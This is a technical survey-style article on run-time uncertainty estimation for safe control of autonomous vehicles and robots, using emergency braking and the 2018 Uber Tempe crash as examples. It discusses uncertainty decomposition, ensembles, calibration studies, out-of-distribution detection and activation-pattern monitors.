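# Run-time uncertainty estimation for the safe control of autonomous systems

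## Why an autonomous system needs to know how uncertain it is

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, drone or warehouse robot, senses its surroundings and acts without a person deciding each step. With run-time uncertainty estimation, the system also computes, while operating, how reliable its outputs are. The estimate may be a probability, such as a 70% chance that the shape ahead is a pedestrian, or a range, such as a distance of 33 metres give or take five. The system can then slow down, take a second look or pass control to a simpler fallback controller.

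Engineers have turned to run-time uncertainty estimates because autonomous systems work in places that nobody can fully describe beforehand. A car on a public road, for example, meets a much wider and less predictable range of conditions than a lift does.

### Emergency braking as an example

Automated emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision looks imminent, overriding the driver if necessary. Twenty manufacturers have met a pledge to put it on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses emergency braking as the running example in its proposal for engineering safe autonomous systems. The example is suitable because both kinds of mistake are dangerous. The car may kill a pedestrian it fails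 to detect, or cause a crash by braking hard for no reason.

The system runs a sense-plan-act loop. In the sensing stage, software (usually a neural network) turns camera, radar or laser data into a context model, which lists each nearby object's position, enclosing box and direction of motion. The planning stage uses this model to decide whether to brake. The acting stage applies the brakes if needed, the situation changes, and the loop starts again.

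Rueß and Burton state the safety requirement in one line. Let S be the safety envelope, the set of states known to be safe, and let EB be the braking system, treated as a function from the state before it acts to the state afterwards. The requirement is

EB(S) ⊆ S

or in words: from any state inside the envelope, the system's action leads to another state inside it. "Safe" here has to mean that the braking system can still prevent a crash, even where the driver no longer could.

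A car doing 45 mph that brakes at 7 metres per second squared travels about 29 metres before it stops. If a pedestrian is 33 metres ahead, the car is inside the envelope. But if the distance estimate may be off by five metres, the true gap could be 28 metres, which would put the car outside the envelope. A proof that EB(S) ⊆ S does not help here, because it assumes the state is in S, and the software has only an estimate of the state.

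The envelope also depends on conditions, since no car brakes at 7 metres per second squared on ice. The operational design domain is the list of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers designed and checked the system. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that in 2018 Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, drove themselves only on premapped routes, on urban and rural roads but not highways, at up to 45 mph, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow, with no restriction on lighting.

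### Why the older safety recipe fails

Safety engineers have long relied on a complete specification, behaviour predictable enough to test, and a human who takes over when the machine cannot handle a situation. Rueß and Burton argue that the main software safety standards, ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft, still depend on all three conditions, and that none of them holds for autonomous systems.

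The March 2018 crash in Tempe is a good test of the argument. One of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, the car was inside its operational design domain, and the software reported no sensor or system failure. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and labelled her a vehicle, then alternated between "other" and "vehicle", then settled for a while on "bicycle". It never labelled her a pedestrian because, the NTSB found, the design made no provision for jaywalkers. Each change of label also wiped her tracking history, so the software kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane.

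The specification had a gap, and the operator did not make up for it. The software registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second so that she could take over, but it did not alert her that the delay had begun. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the previous five seconds. Rueß and Burton argue more generally that emergency braking has to work faster than humans can react, so even an attentive person is a poor backup.

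The NTSB's timeline shows many signs of doubt that the design did not use. By 2.7 seconds before impact, the system had changed its label for the pedestrian several times, and the car was still roughly 50 metres away. Even though Uber's software applied the brakes gradually, the car could have stopped from that speed in about 42 metres. A rule that slowed the car when the label kept changing might have saved her.

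Braking whenever it was in doubt would also have made the car brake for many harmless objects, such as plastic bags. Uber held back braking because of concerns about false alarms, and regulators still face the same problem. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline for its stricter emergency-braking rule from 2029 to 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, current systems still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and the agency also wants data on false braking. Since blanket caution would cause too many false alarms, the car needs some measure of how uncertain it is.

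Rueß and Burton attribute the loss of testability to non-determinism, meaning that the same situation can produce different behaviour. This seems too broad to me as a description of the neural network itself, which they elsewhere call a deterministic function.

 The harder problem is that nobody can predict how a network will behave between the points that engineers have tested.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which three 2023 models were driven at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy on a dark track, with varied clothing and lighting. The Honda CR-V had earned the second-best grade, "advanced", in the institute's regular night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. But when the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs, like those on road workers' clothing, neither the Honda nor the Mazda CX-5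 slowed. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. More light made the Mazda brake much harder for a dummy in black but slightly less for one in white. Three cars are a small sample, and the institute does not know why the strips caused trouble, but a tester who had tried only black clothes would have had no reason to expect these results.

### Noise, gaps and surprises

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the situation, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) expresses the split through entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The epistemic part is the entropy of the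 current prediction minus the entropy that would remain after training on unlimited data. Suppose a network gives a blurred shape a 50% chance of being a pedestrian, which is an entropy of 1 bit, and training on unlimited data would move that to 90%, or 0.47 bits. Then 0.47 bits of the current uncertainty are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic.

The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until someone measures the coin's exact motion. In practice, measuring additional features can reduce noise that looked irreducible (*JUCAL*, 2026). At night, for example, a shape too blurred to make out on a car's camera may be easy to make out with radar.

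Data are always limited, so a car can only estimate the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and its estimate may be poor. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that widely used methods overestimate the aleatoric part and underestimate the epistemic part because they leave out the model's systematic error, or bias. This is the dangerous direction in which to err, because a lack of knowledge is then treated as ordinary noise. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) partly defends such estimates, arguing that they can be trusted locally, provided they are calibrated.

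Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all outputs given 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. A detector can meet this standard overall and still be badly miscalibrated in some conditions. For example, a detector that always reports 90% confidence could be right 99% of the time by day and 60% of the time at night. If 77 of every 100 detections happen by day and 23 at night, it is right 90% of the time overall, but its confidence at night is far too high. Real braking systems also perform unevenly. IIHS found that pedestrian emergency braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads.

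Dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is too coarse for safety purposes, because a gap that engineers know about calls for different treatment from one that nobody has thought of. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) therefore adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for cases where the model leaves out something that exists. The paper illustrates all three with an imagined universe of two planets. An observer who records only how often each planet appears in each region of space faces aleatoric uncertainty about where it is now. If the planets are lumpy but the observer's equations treat them as points, the error is epistemic, and a better model would reduce it. If a third planet turns up that the model didn't include, the uncertainty is ontological.

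In emergency braking, sensor noise around a pedestrian in plain view creates aleatoric uncertainty. A shortage of training data from snowy roads is a known gap, and engineers can respond by keeping the car out of snow. The software's design did not anticipate the jaywalker in Tempe.

Rueß and Burton blur this distinction in a footnote that equates aleatoric uncertainty with the "known unknown" and epistemic uncertainty with the "unknown unknown". The second pairing is too broad because many gaps in knowledge are known, including one in their own example of a braking system whose estimate of another car's position is uncertain. A white-paper version published about two weeks later uses the term "ontological" for conditions that designers neglected, but it keeps the footnote.

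Gansch and Adee also give a small worked example, with invented numbers. A camera system can recognise cars and pedestrians. Of the objects it meets, 60% are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. It fails to report 4.5% of the cars and pedestrians, and 70% of the unknown objects. About 63% of the objects it overlooks are therefore unknown ones, though these make up only a tenth of what it meets. The weak point is the 10% figure, because someone has to guess how often the system will meet things that its designers did not think of.

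### Acting on the estimate

Rueß and Burton's central idea is that uncertainty should be "an essential runtime artifact" as well as a concern for designers. Each object in the context model would have confidence levels for its position, motion and existence. If the braking system's estimate of a car's position is too uncertain, the system directs more sensing at that spot until the uncertainty is low enough to choose a safe manoeuvre. If it infers from indirect cues that there may be a car its sensors have not detected, it checks this hypothesis before braking.

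How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose braking unnecessarily has a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000. If there is a 0.5% chance of a pedestrian, driving on has an expected loss of 5 and braking has one of just under 1, so the car should brake. The entropy is only 0.05 bits, which is close to certainty, so a controller that reacted only to high entropy would drive on.

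Rueß and Burton also sketch how doubt about one component becomes doubt about the whole car. If perception is the only part that can cause an accident, then

P(failure) = P(failure | perception faulty) × P(perception faulty)

If perception fails in one of every 1,000 braking situations, and one in 100 of those failures leads to an accident, the risk is one accident per 100,000 braking situations. This assumes that accidents follow only from perception faults, which is a strong assumption. In the Tempe crash, the planning software discarded the tracking history and held back the brakes, and even a perfect figure for perception faults would not have covered either decision.

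Engineers can estimate the probability of a perception fault in two ways. A training-based estimate comes from the learned model and its data. For instance, engineers might train several networks from different starting points and use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. An assurance-based estimate comes from the assurance case, the structured argument that the system is safe, and measures how well the evidence and assumptions support a claim in it. The two estimates can differ. Networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, but if the assurance case assumes that the camera lens is clean, engineers can check that separately. Arguments are hard to quantify, though, and Rueß and Burton concede that existing methods for doing so can give implausible results.

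Their paper is a research outline and reports no experiments. They call it "sketchy and speculative" and say that many of its claims still need to be substantiated or disproved. Evidence on whether any of this makes a car safer has to come from other people's work.

### Other ways to deal with uncertainty

Run-time estimation is one of several measures for handling uncertainty. Gansch and Adee sort these measures into four groups, adapting an older scheme for dealing with faults in computer systems.

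| Approach | What engineers do | Example in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keep the system simple or narrow its operational design domain | Bar automated driving in heavy snow |
| Removal | Find and close gaps, before release or in use | Study field data and update the software |
| Tolerance | Build a system that copes with the uncertainty that remains | Overlap the sensors' fields of view; have the network output its own uncertainty |
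| Forecasting | Estimate how much uncertainty is left and how much will arise | Decide whether the product is ready for release |

Gansch and Adee would start with prevention, because uncertainty that never arises needs no further measures. On open roads, prevention and removal cannot eliminate all uncertainty, so the system has to tolerate some of what remains. Using components that estimate their own uncertainty is one way to do this.

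They write that tolerance is "hardly able to cope" with ontological uncertainty, since a system contains only what its designers knew enough to put into it. They trust removal during use more for handling surprises, which means watching the system in the field and extending the model when something new appears. Uber did this after the crash in Tempe, when it changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is no longer avoidable.

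## Uncertainty estimates that come from the learned model itself

Training-based estimates can use a single output of the network or compare several outputs for the same input. The methods differ mainly in how much extra computation they need and in whether they capture noise, lack of knowledge, or both.

### Estimates from a single network

A network that classifies objects ends with a step, called the softmax, that turns its raw scores into probabilities adding up to 1. For a blurred shape, the output might be 0.53 for "pedestrian" and 0.47 for "not a pedestrian". Entropy condenses these into one number:

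H = −Σ p log₂ p

With two classes, the entropy is 0 bits when one class has a probability of 1, and 1 bit when both have 0.5. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation per frame, since the car needs the probabilities anyway. But the probabilities come from a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and another set might have fitted the training data equally well. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that a single model's entropy cannot represent this epistemic uncertainty. The entropy may still rise on unfamiliar inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to.

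For a distance or a position, the network can output a variance σ² along with its best guess. Training then minimises

error² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

Suppose the guess is wrong by 5 metres. The loss is 12.5 if the network gave a σ of 1 metre, 3.0 if it gave 20 metres, and 2.1, the minimum, if it gave 5 metres. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical size of the error in similar scenes. This method also takes one pass through the network, and it captures aleatoric uncertainty. However, σ may be far too small in kinds of scene that were missing from the training data, because the network has had no errors there to learn from.

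Evidential networks are meant to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. They output the parameters of a distribution over probabilities, and these parameters work like counts of evidence. Counts of 53 to 47 and of 5.3 to 4.7 both put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.53, but the larger counts represent ten times as much evidence. A low total indicates epistemic uncertainty. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) uses such outputs to control a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The controller chooses actions that meet its safety constraint across a set of distributions that are plausible given the evidence.

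Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the scale of the evidence is hard to calibrate and that basic evidential networks tend to be overconfident far from their training data. This overconfidence is a serious weakness in a car, where warnings matter most for those inputs.

### Estimates from several predictions

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Its prediction is an average over all possible weights w, each counted according to how plausible the training data D make it:

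p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so the software draws, say, ten sets of weights and runs the network once with each. The spread of the ten predictions reflects epistemic uncertainty, and the noise within each prediction reflects aleatoric uncertainty. The distribution over weights is also an approximation, and a common version fits a separate bell curve to each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, such approximations usually concentrate around one solution when many quite different ones fit the data, so they understate epistemic uncertainty.

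Dropout is an approximation that takes less computing. During training, it randomly switches off some of the network's units so that the network does not depend too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally disable it afterwards, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani showed that leaving it on can serve as approximate Bayesian inference. The car runs the same image through the network ten times, with different units off each time, and measures the spread of the outputs. Training takes no more computing than usual, but ten passes take about ten times as much as one. Dropout also stays close to one solution, and the spread depends on the dropout rate, which engineers have to choose.

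A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting weights. The car runs all of them on each frame. When the networks predict a distance, the total variance is the average of their predicted variances (aleatoric) plus the variance of their predicted distances (epistemic). If three networks predict that a pedestrian is 30, 33 and 36 metres away, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the total variance is 4 + 6 = 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.2 metres.

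| Method | What the car computes | Cost per frame | Uncertainty captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | One set of probabilities and its entropy | One pass | Mostly aleatoric |
| Predicted variance | A best guess and its variance | One pass | Aleatoric |
| Evidential network | A distribution over probabilities | One pass | Both, in principle |
| Bayesian network | Predictions from several sampled sets of weights | One pass per sample | Both |
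| Dropout at run time | Predictions with different units switched off | One pass per repetition | Both, but too little epistemic far from the training data |
| Deep ensemble | Predictions from separately trained networks | One pass and one stored network per member | Both |

The extra passes delay each decision, which matters in a moving vehicle. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) measured this delay for a robot arm in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. Comparing two networks added 89 milliseconds to each decision, and comparing four added 251. A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 5 metres in 251 milliseconds. Running the networks in parallel would reduce the delay but require more hardware.

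Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, consider full ensembles too computationally demanding for real-time driving. Their detector finds objects using learned vectors called queries. Training produces several groups of queries, and the detector normally uses only one of them afterward. GroupEnsemble keeps them all, runs them through the shared network in a single pass, and compares the resulting boxes to estimate uncertainty. Combined with dropout, it outperforms deep ensembles on several measures with a fraction of the computation.

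Ensemble members that share parts of a network can also be too similar for their disagreement to carry much information. Gillis and Trappenberg describe BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights and turned out to make nearly identical predictions.

### Splitting entropy into noise and disagreement

For classes, the usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to compare the entropy of the average prediction with the average entropy of the individual predictions:

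total entropy = average entropy (aleatoric) + disagreement (epistemic)

The disagreement term is called mutual information, because it measures how much knowing which network made a prediction would reveal about the predicted class.

Suppose five networks estimate the probability of a pedestrian as 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.53, and its entropy is about 1.00 bit. The five separate entropies average about 0.59 bits, which leaves 0.41 bits of disagreement. If all five networks had given 0.53, the entropy of the mean would still be about 1.00 bit, but all of it would count as noise and none as disagreement.

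The car should probably brake in both cases, since the chance of a pedestrian is 0.53 either way. Knowing whether the networks disagree is more useful for deciding whether to collect more training data. Disagreement suggests that more examples of such scenes would help. If the networks agree on 0.53 and are right, more examples from the same camera will not reduce the uncertainty.

The average entropy of five networks is only an estimate of the entropy that would remain after training on unlimited data, because all five were trained on limited data. Much recent criticism concerns how poor this estimate can be.

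One objection to mutual information is that it measures disagreement inconsistently. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several properties it lacks, one of which is that the same spread of predictions should count equally wherever it occurs. For example, two networks that predict probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 are as far apart as two that predict 0.05 and 0.25, but mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.06 for the second. The paper uses variance instead, which is 0.01 for both pairs. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) collects several other alternatives based on entropy. One of them, reverse mutual information, gives 0.59 bits for the five networks above, compared with 0.41 for mutual information. A controller with a threshold of 0.5 bits would therefore raise an alarm if it used reverse mutual information but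 not if it used mutual information.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that when the networks are confident, the formula limits how much uncertainty it can attribute to disagreement. Suppose four networks rule out a pedestrian completely and a fifth gives a probability of 0.1. All the doubt comes from the fifth network, yet the formula attributes 0.09 bits to noise and only 0.05 to disagreement. No other five predictions with the same average would give a higher figure for disagreement. With N networks, this kind of limit applies when the average entropy is below 1/N bits, or 0.2 bits for five networks. They proved where the limit lies for two classes and conjecture it for more.

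The problem grows with network size, since larger networks tend to be more confident. When Christensen and colleagues scaled their image classifiers from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share fell to about 20%. They cite Kirsch (2025), who suggests that a large network itself behaves like an ensemble and averages away differences that would otherwise appear between networks. In a car, a fixed threshold on disagreement could therefore stop working after an upgrade to a larger network, even if the training data had the same gaps.

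Defenders of the split have replied in different ways. Christensen and colleagues themselves found that adding networks raises the epistemic share but takes more computation. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) concedes that the two kinds are often not cleanly separable, but keeps mutual information because it works well for tasks such as finding misclassified inputs. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that the split is meaningful if the model is calibrated in a stronger sense, which covers its whole spread of predictions. The model's aleatoric estimate then equals the true average noise over a group of similar inputs. This guarantee holds for the group, not for the single frame on which the car has to act.

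### When the networks share a mistake

A better formula would not help if all the networks were wrong in the same way. Suppose none of the training images shows a person wearing reflective strips, and all five networks give such a person a probability of 0.02. The average entropy is 0.14 bits and the disagreement is zero, so by these measures the ensemble's prediction is nearly certain and more data would not help.

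Random starting weights make the networks in an ensemble differ, but the networks can still share errors caused by a gap in their training data. If five networks each missed one pedestrian in 100 and their errors were independent, all five would miss the same pedestrian once in 10 billion cases, but if a shared gap made them miss the same pedestrians, all five would miss one in 100. Real ensembles lie between these extremes, and Keller and colleagues note that members often converge to similar functions. The extent to which members share errors cannot be measured from their disagreement, because they can agree when they are all wrong as well as when they are all right.

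Repeated passes through a single network can be just as uninformative. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors on pictures in unfamiliar styles, while randomly skipping parts of the network or leaving dropout on. On tattoos, the accuracy of the Faster R-CNN detector fell by about 76%, and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. RT-DETR lost about 69% of its accuracy, but its entropy barely moved, so a driving system that relied on that entropy would have had almost no warning.

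### Tests under changed conditions

In a classic 2019 test of these methods, Ovadia and colleagues gradually degraded the inputs and measured accuracy and calibration. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, ensembles held up best and dropout did worse. Networks that were well calibrated on familiar data could be confidently wrong on the degraded data. Ensembles have been the standard for comparison ever since, but recent results from driving are less favourable to them.

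*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that place 3D boxes around objects in nuScenes, a large set of recordings from city driving. It compared a plain detector with a six-network ensemble and with six dropout passes. On familiar camera data, neither method brought stated confidence closer to actual precision. The average gap was 8.6 percentage points for the plain detector, 9.1 for the ensemble and 9.5 for dropout. For the position of objects, a predicted variance had a calibration error of 4.4%, compared with 28.9% for the ensemble's spread.

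The ensemble did badly partly because its networks' boxes must be matched before they can be compared. If six networks each draw boxes around a row of traffic cones, the software has to match the boxes that belong to the same cone. It often merged boxes from neighbouring cones instead. This is a problem with detection in crowded scenes more than with ensembles, but cars often drive through such scenes.

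Beemelmanns and colleagues then corrupted the data in ten ways, at three levels of severity. The plain detector's confidence gap rose from 8.6 to 13.0 points with cameras and from 15.5 to 22.5 points with lidar, which measures distance by laser. Correcting the confidence afterwards, separately for each class of object, cut the camera gap to 3.0 points on familiar data, but only to 7.4 points on corrupted data.

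Other studies avoid the matching problem by labelling every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road, car or person. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), four-network ensembles beat the alternatives on most measures but not on calibration. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found much the same on corrupted images. Under mild corruption, an ensemble raised the score for correct labelling from 70.2 to 77.2 but did not reliably correct the confidence estimates. Ensembles seem to improve accuracy more reliably than calibration.

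Training the networks on different data may reduce the mistakes they share. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, trained one network on city streets and another on highways. They compared a plain average of the two with a "mixture of experts", in which a small third network sets the weight of each prediction. On 1,421 images of scene types absent from training, the mixture was better calibrated than the average on nearly every measure. It also gave more reliable uncertainty estimates under 19 types of image corruption. However, the third network favoured one expert about as strongly on unfamiliar scenes as on familiar ones, so its weights alone could not be used to detect unfamiliar scenes.

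The severity of the change in conditions also affects how well these estimates work. In tests on satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that for one model an ensemble reduced the calibration error by 0.026 under moderate cloud but increased it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of farm images, reports that a low-compute, single-pass method was among the best calibrated on familiar data and the worst once conditions changed. A good score on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that an estimate will work when the car is in unfamiliar conditions.

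Robots allow a more direct test, because researchers can check whether high uncertainty comes before a failure. Römer and colleagues studied policies (programs that choose a robot's actions) that start from random noise and refine it in small steps into a movement. They trained two copies and measured how much their refinement steps differed, giving more weight to the later steps. They raised an alarm when the difference exceeded a threshold set from 10 to 20 successful runs.

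Across two simulated settings and a real robot arm, the alarm had a balanced accuracy of 72%, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag. Guessing would give 50%, and the best rival method reached 64%. With four copies instead of two, accuracy on the real arm rose from 73% to 78%. An alarm this accurate is useful for a robot that stacks bowls, but it would be a poor safeguard for people nearby if it were their only protection.

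Keller and colleagues repeated the simulated part of this work and found that, across ten household tasks, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.75 with failure. The entropy of a single policy's language output had essentially no correlation with failure (−0.09). The number of training demonstrations for each task was a better predictor than either, at 0.82. Within a task, the disagreement was barely better than chance at ranking which starting positions would lead to failure, scoring 0.55 where chance is 0.5.

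The disagreement mostly showed which tasks the training data covered. Some of the remaining failures were also unpredictable. After extra training, differences between repeated runs from the same starting position accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes. For a car, this suggests that disagreement may be better at flagging a category of unfamiliar scenes than at picking out a dangerous moment in a familiar one.

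Averaging an uncertainty score over a whole run can also hide a dangerous moment. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes failed robot runs in which uncertainty was low almost throughout and spiked only briefly as the failure began. The paper therefore takes the maximum over short windows instead of the average.

### Controllers that learn by trial and error

The same ideas apply to planning. In reinforcement learning, a controller uses rewards and penalties to learn which actions to take. Many such controllers estimate a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. These controllers pick an action in any state, including states unlike any in their training.

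Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, describe how an ensemble can guard against this. Engineers train several controllers on different samples of the experience. In well-practised states, their Q-values converge, and elsewhere they vary. The system then follows a simple rule:

- if the variance of Q(s, a) is below a threshold, take the action with the highest average Q-value
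- otherwise, hand over to a backup policy.

Engineers can make shared mistakes less likely by adding a different fixed random function to each controller's Q-value. Training cancels out the function's effect in states with plenty of experience, but in unfamiliar states the random functions make the controllers' Q-values differ.

Disagreement can also be harmless. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, half the controllers may choose each side, even in a familiar situation. A rule that handed over control whenever the chosen actions differed would then interrupt the robot unnecessarily. Eilers and colleagues count how many controllers choose each action, find the most similar familiar state, and subtract the disagreement that already exists there. The remaining disagreement should reflect unfamiliarity. Their method could distinguish harmless disagreement from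 unfamiliarity in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares, but finding the most similar familiar state is much harder on a real road.

Driving policies that learn from examples may face the same ambiguity. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured how much the speeds proposed by an ensemble varied along simulated routes in CARLA. The variation spiked around intersections and bends, mostly where the car was interacting with other traffic. The signal is useful because these places are risky, but a careful driver there might also reasonably either go or wait.

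## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and coming failures

When all the networks in an ensemble have the same gap in their training data, they can all give the same wrong answer. A run-time monitor can avoid this problem by comparing the input itself with the training data. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it differs from the data used to train and test the network.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) sorts detection methods partly by how they attach to the network. A filter is part of the network and works from its features or outputs. It adds little computation, but its quality depends on the network's. A wrapper is a second model placed around the network, and engineers can tune it separately.

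The survey also sorts methods by the labels they need. Supervised detectors learn from examples marked as familiar or unfamiliar, and unsupervised ones need no labels. Semi-supervised detectors usually learn from familiar data alone and draw a boundary around it. Most of the run-time methods in the survey are semi-supervised wrappers, which makes sense because nobody can collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input.

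The kind of change matters too. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when a car trained on daytime images drives at night. In a semantic shift, the labels change, as when a new type of road sign appears. Some changes are sudden, like a lighting failure in a warehouse, and others are slow, like crops growing around a farm robot. A monitor that checks only single images could miss a slow change, so it also needs to track averages over time.

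### Scoring unfamiliarity

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel. Monitors usually compare features instead, meaning the list of numbers h(x) that a late layer of the network computes from an image x. A simple score is the distance to the nearest training image:

u(x) = minᵢ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖

where xᵢ runs over all the training images. If a network had only two features, a new image at (6, 5) whose nearest training image is at (3, 1) would score 5.

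To set the threshold, engineers compute the score for familiar images that they kept out of training. With 1,000 such images, they might sort the scores and put the threshold at the 950th, so that about 5% of familiar images trigger an alarm. (Conformal prediction gives this step a formal guarantee.) At that rate, a camera that takes ten frames a second would trigger a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a car would need a stricter threshold or a rule that raises the alarm only when several frames in a row exceed it.

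Other distance scores account for how much each feature normally varies. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, in units of the data's usual spread. Density methods estimate how common similar inputs were in training.

Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. After training on familiar images, it rebuilds similar ones well, so the error ‖x − x̂‖² between an image x and its rebuilt version x̂ serves as a score of unfamiliarity. Hodge and colleagues report that this score is less accurate near the edge of the familiar data, and that adding the Mahalanobis distance helps. They also warn that a new object may share its texture or shape with a familiar one, making the two hard to distinguish with any method based on learned features.

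### Comparing activation patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record which neurons are active instead of measuring distances between features. They use a layer whose neurons output zero unless their input is positive, so each image produces a pattern of ones (on) and zeros (off). After training, they run the training images through the network again and store the patterns of correctly classified images separately for each class.

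The "comfort zone" for class c contains the stored patterns and any pattern close to one of them:

Z(c, γ) = {p : H(p, p′) ≤ γ for some stored pattern p′ of class c}

Here H is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. If 001 is a stored pattern and γ = 1, the zone also includes 101, 011 and 000. When the network assigns an image to class c, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern is outside that class's zone. The storage method can handle only about 200 neurons in practice, so in large layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the decision.

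Engineers choose γ by gradually raising it on labeled validation images until an alarm is reasonably likely to mean a misclassification. In Cheng and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the network misclassified 119 of every 10,000 images. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 766 of the 10,000, including 82 of the errors. With γ = 2, it flagged only 60, including 19 errors. Alarms were more likely to indicate errors at the larger tolerance, but the monitor missed 100 of the 119 errors.

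The trade-off was much better for stop signs. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the share of images flagged from 33% to 4.6% and increased the share of flagged images that were errors from 10% to 55%. These percentages match a set of 240 images in which the monitor with γ = 3 flagged 11, six of them errors, so the result is based on very few cases.

Later work has varied what the monitor stores. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also covers monitors that store each neuron's lowest and highest values across the training data. Yatbaz et al. (2024), in *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, combine patterns from several layers of the detector.

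Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor should be easier to certify than a statistical one, because it raises an alarm only when a pattern is outside the zone. An alarm does guarantee that the pattern is new, but not that the network has misclassified the input. Even with γ = 2, the network had correctly classified about two thirds of the digits that the monitor flagged.

### Unfamiliar inputs can be harmless, and familiar ones can cause failures

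Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "in-distribution" as if it meant "safe". A car may brake correctly for a purple lorry even if there were none in its training data, and it may fail on an object that appears there many times.

The nearest-neighbour score shows the second problem most clearly. The nearest training image to any training image is itself, so u(x) = 0 whether or not the network classifies it correctly. The digit network in Cheng and colleagues' study misclassified 0.66% of its training images, and a nearest-neighbour monitor would give all of these the lowest possible score. Storing patterns only from correctly classified images helps somewhat, but a misclassified image can still have the same pattern as a correctly classified one.

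The survey illustrates the different gaps with road signs. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a third sign that is in the training data, because of the training settings engineers chose. A distance score is likely to flag the Chinese sign, but it may well rate the third sign as familiar.

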